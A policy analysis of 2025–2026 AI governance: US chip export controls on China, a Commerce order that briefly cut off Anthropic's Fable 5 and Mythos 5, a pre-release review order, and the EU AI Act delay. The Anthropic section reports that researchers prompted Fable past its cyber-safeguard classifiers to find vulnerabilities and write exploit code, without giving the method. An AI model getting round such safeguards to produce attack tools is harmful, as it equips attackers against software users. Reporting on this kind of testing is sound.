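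Allied objections fit better with which controls Trump dropped and which he kept. Tier 2 included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, and partner governments protested alongside industry. None of the controls he kept ranked friendly countries this way. His administration also wanted these countries as customers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

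Even so, the allies' complaint justified a smaller change than the one BIS made. BIS could have moved Poland and other allies into tier 1 while keeping the caps for countries where diversion was more likely. The Supreme Court had faulted the seatbelt regulators for similarly going further than their reasons justified, but a court could not easily have faulted BIS for this.

The remaining explanation is timing. Biden's officials issued the Diffusion Rule in their last week and set the compliance date four months into the next administration. Trump's officials could easily abandon it because companies did not yet have to obey it and no country had come to depend on it. But a late rule was not bound to be abandoned. On 16 January, the day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS published the Due Diligence Rule, which requires chip factories and packaging companies to look more closely at who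 designs the chips they handle. It took effect immediately, although companies had two more weeks to comply with some parts. The new administration kept that rule, and in November 2026 it narrowed the ways a factory can treat a chip designed by a Chinese company as uncontrolled.

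## Selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. By December it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far more powerful chip that earlier rules had kept out of China. In November 2026 it tightened controls again, restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The same president was in office throughout, so a change of government does not explain these changes of direction.

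### The H20: restricted in April 2025, released in July

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's limits, so it could sell the chip in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 and AMD's MI308. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion and AMD expected the change to cost it about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

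Three months later both companies announced that officials had promised them licences. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, describes the trade talks behind the change, in which the United States lifted several export controls and China agreed to sell more of the rare-earth minerals needed for many high-tech products. American negotiators had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, acknowledged that it had been, and called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". In August Trump said that the two companies would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

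The minerals and the money did not make the chips any less useful to a Chinese military laboratory, so the reversal was dilution by this report's definitions. A defender could reply that the April restriction was always a bargaining tool, and that dropping it only restored the protection that existed in March. That argument has some force for the H20 but does not apply to the H200, which the United States had barred from China all along.

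The promised licences were slow to arrive. In August 2025 officials told Reuters that Commerce had its worst backlog of licence applications in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. BIS took an average of 38 days to answer an application in 2023, but much longer by mid-2025, partly because experienced staff had left and posts in the offices dealing with China were vacant. The staff shortage mattered more after January 2026, when BIS promised to judge H200 applications individually.

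### The H200 and the 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. Trump had recently met President Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him for months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Trump's December decision to allow H200 sales went much further than undoing the April restriction. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H20, which he had allowed in July, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368. The H200 therefore has nearly seven times the raw processing power of the H20.

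Trump first described the payment as a share of revenue, then on 14 January 2026 imposed a 25% tariff on importing chips such as the H200 into the United States, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Under the BIS rule that took effect the next day, officials would look favourably only on chips exported from the United States after testing there. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so a chip bound for China would presumably travel from Taiwan to the United States, incur the tariff and be tested before being exported. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips would be routed through the United States and taxed as imports.

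### What the January 2026 rule requires

The January rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to users in China or Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, matters because a fast processor running a large AI model often has to wait for data.

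The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for either number, but named two products that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is less than 1% below the limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products that the companies already sold.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must also meet these conditions:

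| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| US supply | The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users |
| Volume | Exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments for use in the United States, measured in total TPP |
| Use | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes |
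| Customer screening | The buyer has procedures to stop barred parties from using the chips remotely, and names its intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places |
| Trained models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users |
| Site security | A description of how the buyer physically protects the chips |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' performance before export |

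The volume cap is looser than it may sound because it is based on everything the exporter has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia has delivered 1 million H200s for use in the United States, it can send 500,000 to China, which would give Chinese buyers a third of the two countries' combined total. The cap will stop growing as American customers move on to newer chips, but it never depends on how many chips would make a difference to China's armed forces.

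Several of the other conditions protect American customers rather than national security. The supply condition prevents shortages at home. The laboratory test confirms a chip's speed, usually from a sample of each batch, but cannot show what a buyer will do with the chip. The conditions on use and screening address the security risk, but the exporter depends on its Chinese customer for much of the information they require. BIS promised to check the relevant certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate".

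Still, this relaxation was more careful than the supercomputer rules of 1996, which left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian. This time officials had to approve each application. They also kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from outside the United States and for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Alibaba could apply under the new policy for H200s in Hangzhou, but not for the same chips in a data centre in Singapore.

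### What BIS offered as evidence

BIS cited no study or data in the rule, apart from an estimate that exporters would submit 100 more applications a year. It wrote that the change was "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", but didn't explain how selling chips to the main U.S. rival would ensure those benefits. It also classified improved national security as the rule's primary benefit, which exempted the rule from an executive order on cutting regulation.

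In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a slightly fuller reason. He said controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Technological change can justify relaxing controls, as it did when desktop computers reached the performance limits set for supercomputers. But BIS did not try to show that chips like the H200 had become commonplace or that China could get equivalents elsewhere, as this justification would have required.

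The January rule relied on the exporter to certify that the chips were not for Chinese military use, and did not assess such use itself. It contained none of the three findings that Congress had required for supercomputers, though no statute required them for AI chips. By this report's definitions, the rule was dilution, although its safeguards replaced some of the protection that the presumption of denial had provided.

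### Would sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia?

A policy can be wise even if the government does not argue for it properly, and there was a serious argument for selling the chips. AI developers write programs for a particular maker's chips and software, and switching takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia, they have less reason to adapt their work to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Huawei also loses sales that would pay for its next designs. A ban gives Huawei a large market with no strong competitor. Huang called the controls a "failure" for this reason. He also wanted "the American tech stack to be the global standard", much as the dollar is the standard currency.

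This argument assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy the chips they want. According to Covington, Beijing reportedly told companies in January 2026, within days of the rule, that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research. By July it was prepared to let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy limited quantities for training AI models, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference, which means running a finished model. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes these details to The Information, a technology publication, which put the likely total below 200,000 chips.

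Beijing was thus giving Huawei a protected market regardless of what Washington allowed. It admitted American chips for the job Chinese chips did worst and tried to reserve the rest of the demand for domestic makers. On those terms, American sales do little to slow Huawei, and they help Chinese developers while Huawei's products are inadequate.

The best reply is that Washington caused this itself by cutting off H20 sales and then restoring them within three months as part of a trade bargain, which gave Beijing a good reason to avoid relying on American suppliers. A steadier policy might have produced more dependence. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign companies as domestic ones improved. Under that policy, Beijing will probably limit imports of any American chip once it has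 a usable substitute.

Chinese companies also kept buying American chips that needed no such exception. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If these orders go through, sales of less powerful chips can keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software without the H200.

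### Would sales help China's military and its AI developers?

Members of Trump's own party opposed the sales, as did Democrats. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in a committee statement (2026) that AI chips "drive everything taking place on the battlefields in Iran, Russia, and Ukraine". Witnesses at a January hearing did not think China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they warned that the chips could accelerate its AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200 chips to China* (2026).

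The two dangers need to be assessed with different evidence. Gupta and Reddie's finding that battlefield systems can run small models on modest hardware weakens the claim that an army needs H200s for its drones. But training a leading general-purpose model takes very large numbers of powerful chips, and such a model could later help with cyberattacks, intelligence analysis or weapons research. The more plausible worry is therefore that the sales would strengthen Chinese AI as a whole, including its military uses, which a certificate from the first buyer cannot rule out.

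The administration answered that these chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The H200 is slower than Nvidia's newer B300, which has about 3.4 times its TPP, but buyers can make up some of that difference by buying more chips. In October 2026, unofficial dealers in China offered a server with eight H200s for about 6 million yuan ($900,000) and servers with chips from the newer Blackwell family for more than 20 million yuan. The prices differ by about as much as the processing power, which suggests that Chinese buyers valued the H200 in proportion to its processing power and did not consider it obsolete.

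The relevant comparison for the control is between the H200 and the chips China could otherwise get. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese production has probably grown since, but CNA reported in November 2026 that Chinese chips still did not match the H200's capabilities. The price of an H200 server had also tripled within a year. A general shortage of computing power explains some of that rise, but buyers would be unlikely to have paid the higher price if a comparable Chinese product had been plentiful.

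The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest the developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. If that is right, American hardware still matters to China's best developers, and they have been getting access to it by other routes.

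On this evidence, the case against the sales was stronger than the case for them, because the H200 was not freely available from anyone else and Beijing's import policy had removed most of the benefit Huang expected. How much harm the relaxation did depends on how many chips arrived in China.

### What Commerce approved and what reached China

Export licence records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Mast used the Export Control Reform Act to release those for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and Commerce had approved 879,868, or about 26%. Some of the remaining applications may have been pending rather than refused. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of 11 May.

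The approved quantities raise doubts about whether officials reviewed each buyer individually. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD was also approved to sell about 75,000 chips each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and to the ride-hailing company DiDi. Because these customers' businesses differ so much, officials were probably applying a standard ceiling. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, questioned whether Commerce had carried out "any serious national security review". Nvidia replied that its licences had "strict conditions and limited volumes".

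The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) names four of the approved buyers: Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. Together they account for 31% of the total, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes to have links to China's military. The approvals did not break the January rule, which excludes military users and companies on Commerce's Entity List (foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods) but not companies on the Pentagon's list. Being on the Pentagon's list does not show that a company would use these chips for military work, but it is a warning that an assessment of military use would have had to discuss.

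Deliveries began in the summer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had begun admitting H200s but required companies to keep outside the mainland most of the chips their US licenses covered. Both governments were now deciding case by case whether to let the chips through. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

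Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes both the H20 and the H200. The figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, whereas the unofficial server price a year earlier works out at nearly $40,000 per chip. At prices in the tens of thousands of dollars, $2.4 billion would cover roughly 100,000 chips, which fits better with the deliveries of about 10,000 each. Nvidia had probably not yet recorded the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, unless Reuters' sources overstated their number.

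On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or for how long. The financial cost was small, as the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). BIS had approved far more chips than Beijing let in, so the low deliveries are poor evidence that the American safeguards worked. The stockpile in Hong Kong is already outside the United States, and if Beijing changed its policy, those chips could reach Chinese data centres much faster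 than BIS could have approved a new sale.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule that BIS released in mid-November requires a licence once a data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. If all the chips that Commerce had approved for sale to Chinese companies since December were H200s or MI325Xs, they would have totalled at least 13.9 billion TPP, more than 1,100 times that threshold.

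The rule covers more of a business relationship than older export controls did. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier must look past its direct customer to any Chinese company for which that customer trains or provides models. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also applies after delivery. The National Law Review notes that an operator with chips already installed needs permission if it later begins serving restricted companies above the threshold. Operators already doing so had 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

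The legal basis is less secure than that of the January rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because nothing physical or digital passed to the customer. WilmerHale observes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which implied that it did not already have that power. A data-centre company could argue that BIS has exceeded its authority, but it would have to meet the strict standard that the D.C. Circuit applied to the Chinese textile company.

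The first effects appeared within days. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300 chips. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese chip designers because another part of the rule had made it harder to treat those chips as uncontrolled. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

These reactions suggest that renting had mattered more to Chinese companies than buying the H200. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027. Licensed Hopper sales had been less than $10 billion a year. Kress expected no loss of total revenue, because customers elsewhere were waiting for the chips.

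Her answer weakens the claim that American chipmakers need Chinese buyers to stay ahead, at least while demand exceeds supply. It also raises the question of whether exporters can comply with the January rule, which requires them to certify that sales to China do not delay orders from American customers. If American customers are waiting longer than usual, it would be hard to certify any further H200 sales, though the backlog may come from other countries or fall within normal delivery times.

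Huang's argument for keeping Chinese companies dependent also supports renting chips to them more than selling them. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still learns Nvidia's software, and its access is easier to withdraw. Yet the administration first relaxed controls on sales, which are harder to reverse, and then restricted rentals. Chinese companies were renting Blackwell chips that they could not buy under any licence, which explains why officials wanted to stop the rentals but not why they allowed sales of the H200.

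### The Entity List additions of 23 November

Lau and colleagues report that Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, and that US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. They describe Megaspeed as a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and China calls the spying accusation groundless. The reports about Huang and the former executive nonetheless increased pressure in Congress for tighter chip controls.

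On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will apply a presumption of denial.

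BIS asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS waited another seventeen months to list the company, so the timing does not suggest that it acted as soon as it saw the risk. McGuire also pointed out that the listing omitted the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology, which could matter because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS rejected this reading and said that nobody could lawfully send Megaspeed advanced AI chips, wherever they were made.

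One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity. Alibaba said that the listing was an error and that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS did not list Alibaba itself, for which it had approved 75,000 H200s earlier in the year.

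## The June 2026 US restriction on access to an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching them. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The same administration had earlier revoked Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers and stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

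### What Commerce ordered and who lost access

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts, so anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards might gain a powerful tool for attacks.

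The Commerce Department imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, and the department does not publish it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not American citizens, permanent residents or US companies.

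Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence use by China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

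The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Access returned in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Release to selected partners |
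| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence dropped for listed organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence dropped for all users | Licence dropped for all users |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations |

Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving other partners access to Mythos, so officials kept some say over who used the more dangerous model even after the licence requirement ended.

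### Is remote use of a model an export?

Exporting a chip, or a copy of a model's weights, means sending it abroad. A Fable user in London sends text to a server and gets a reply, but receives neither the weights nor the program code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated such remote use of software as outside export controls, so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives saw a need for new law in January, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use.

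Under a different rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore depended partly on whether answering a prompt releases the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the claim that it does "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

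That exclusion weakens what may be the government's best argument, which is about distillation. A rival developer can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing so. But the *Review* essay argues that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

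Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein considered another theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This could justify licensing certain dangerous answers. However, the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, restricted the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items they helped to produce.

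The order's breadth was also a problem. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But officials used a provision about particular users in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, which the firm calls "without precedent".

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had to meet the same strict standard as the Chinese textile company, which is hard to do when the meaning of "release" is arguable. Commerce withdrew the order a week later but reserved the right to reimpose it, so it gave up none of the authority it had claimed. BIS claimed similar authority in November, when it restricted remote access to chips.

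### The reported bypass and the grounds for lifting the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working "cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused.

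Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different description. The company said that the letter contained no specifics, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that three other models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

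This resembles a finding of foreign availability. If Chinese intelligence officers could get the same results from a Chinese model, keeping them away from Fable would achieve little. But the evidence came from the company that wanted the order lifted, and it covered only what Amazon had found, not what a broader bypass might expose.

Commerce explained why it was lifting the control in letters to Anthropic. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress". He said the department had evaluated the risks of diversion and appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In the 30 June letter, Commerce relied on three commitments from Anthropic, which DW lists from a Reuters report: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these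 and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce does not appear to have published any test results, an account of how it evaluated the risks, or the detailed terms of the commitments.

Anthropic published more. It had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It did not give the number of attempts or describe the test. It also wrote that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane's lawyers present this as an independent test, but the public seems to have learned of CAISI's verdict from Anthropic. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

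On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same capability and what would lead the department to rescind the licence requirement. The members wanted an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the control. Spencer Fane points out that his final letter still set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

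Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them about significant bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

### Precaution, mistake or bargain?

The order of events fits a precaution that the government withdrew once the company had dealt with the risk. Officials learned of a bypass, stopped access, worked with the company on a fix and then restored access. The early return of Mythos also fits. Mythos had weaker safeguards than Fable, but Commerce released it only to named organisations, so the danger of diversion was smaller. However, the new classifier targeted only one technique. Anthropic expects people to find other bypasses, probably including one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, so blocking Amazon's method could not show that foreign intelligence services would be unable to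 misuse Fable.

There is also a good case that the restriction lacked sufficient cause from the start. Other models could reproduce the reported results, yet Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. A government that receives an urgent warning can reasonably stop access first and investigate afterwards. But Commerce had 18 days to investigate and published nothing to show that the warning was serious enough to justify the restriction, though it may have had classified evidence.

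Some commentators suspected that the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right. This is only circumstantial evidence that Commerce acted in retaliation. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers, so their concern was not confined to Anthropic.

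The settlement most resembles a bargain in its terms, which went beyond the Amazon bypass to cover future models and general cooperation. In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). But the government obtained terms that concerned security, whereas it had released the H20 chip in return for minerals and revenue. Some of the terms also continued testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

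The evidence best supports the conclusion that the restriction, which the government had never publicly justified, ended through negotiation. Lifting it was not evidence-led by the definitions used here, because Commerce published no findings. It is also hard to call it dilution, because Anthropic had added a new safeguard against the one known bypass and nobody had shown that the licence requirement gave any further protection. If Commerce had said in June which capability worried it and how it had measured that capability, outsiders could have checked whether the risk had fallen.

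Lifting the order could not restore foreign users' confidence that access would last. Woodward and Rogoyski advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep models with downloadable weights as a fallback. Foreign satellite makers responded similarly to American re-export rules by designing satellites without American parts. Replacing a leading AI model is harder, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of states could build their own.

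### The order on reviewing models before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that set up a less restrictive system. Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and another would have made the review mandatory.

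Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Spencer Fane sees a tension between this clause and the compulsory licence that Commerce imposed on Anthropic. The two are legally compatible, however, because the clause limits only what the section itself authorises, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have had no tool except a private directive to one company.

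CBS News, citing an official, reported that the administration had finished the review framework (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. A developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's model may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

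A successor could revoke Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Revocation would not change developers' legal duties, because the order imposes none, and companies could still choose to share models with the government. Nor would it affect the power that Commerce used against Anthropic, which Commerce claimed under the 2018 statute. A successor could also weaken the review without revoking the order. The NSA could raise the classified threshold so that fewer models qualified, and the public would have no way of knowing.

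## The European Union's delay of its high-risk AI rules

On 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties of the EU's AI Act were due to apply, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and the delay in November 2025, both times under President Ursula von der Leyen. The European Parliament and several national governments changed between the two proposals.

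### The duties and their original dates

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems that help people make sensitive decisions, for example about hiring, education, credit or policing. Others are embedded in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, where a fault could injure someone.

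The developer of a high-risk system must assess its risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. A developer of software that ranks job applicants, for instance, would have to look for bias in the data and let a recruiter override the ranking. Some organisations that use these systems, including public authorities, must first assess the likely effect on people's fundamental rights.

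The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The bans applied from February 2025. The high-risk duties were to follow on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for embedded ones.

The act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but authorities presume that a company following one complies with the act. Without a standard, a company has to decide what level of accuracy is adequate, and an authority may later disagree.

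### What the Commission proposed and what the negotiators changed

The European Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission wrote that standards and guidance were late. Member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the act and the bodies that would inspect some systems. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had confirmed that enough of this support was available, or on a final deadline if that came first.

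The European Parliament voted for changes on 26 March 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, talks with national governments failed in late April, then produced a deal on 7 May after nine hours of negotiation. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (law firm Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The process took just over eight months.

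The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), differs from the proposal in several ways:

| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for embedded high-risk systems | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
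| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Public registration of systems that the developer considers exempt from the high-risk duties | Required | Dropped | Required, with fewer details |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Developers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All developers and users, if necessary | All developers and users, if strictly necessary |
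| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |

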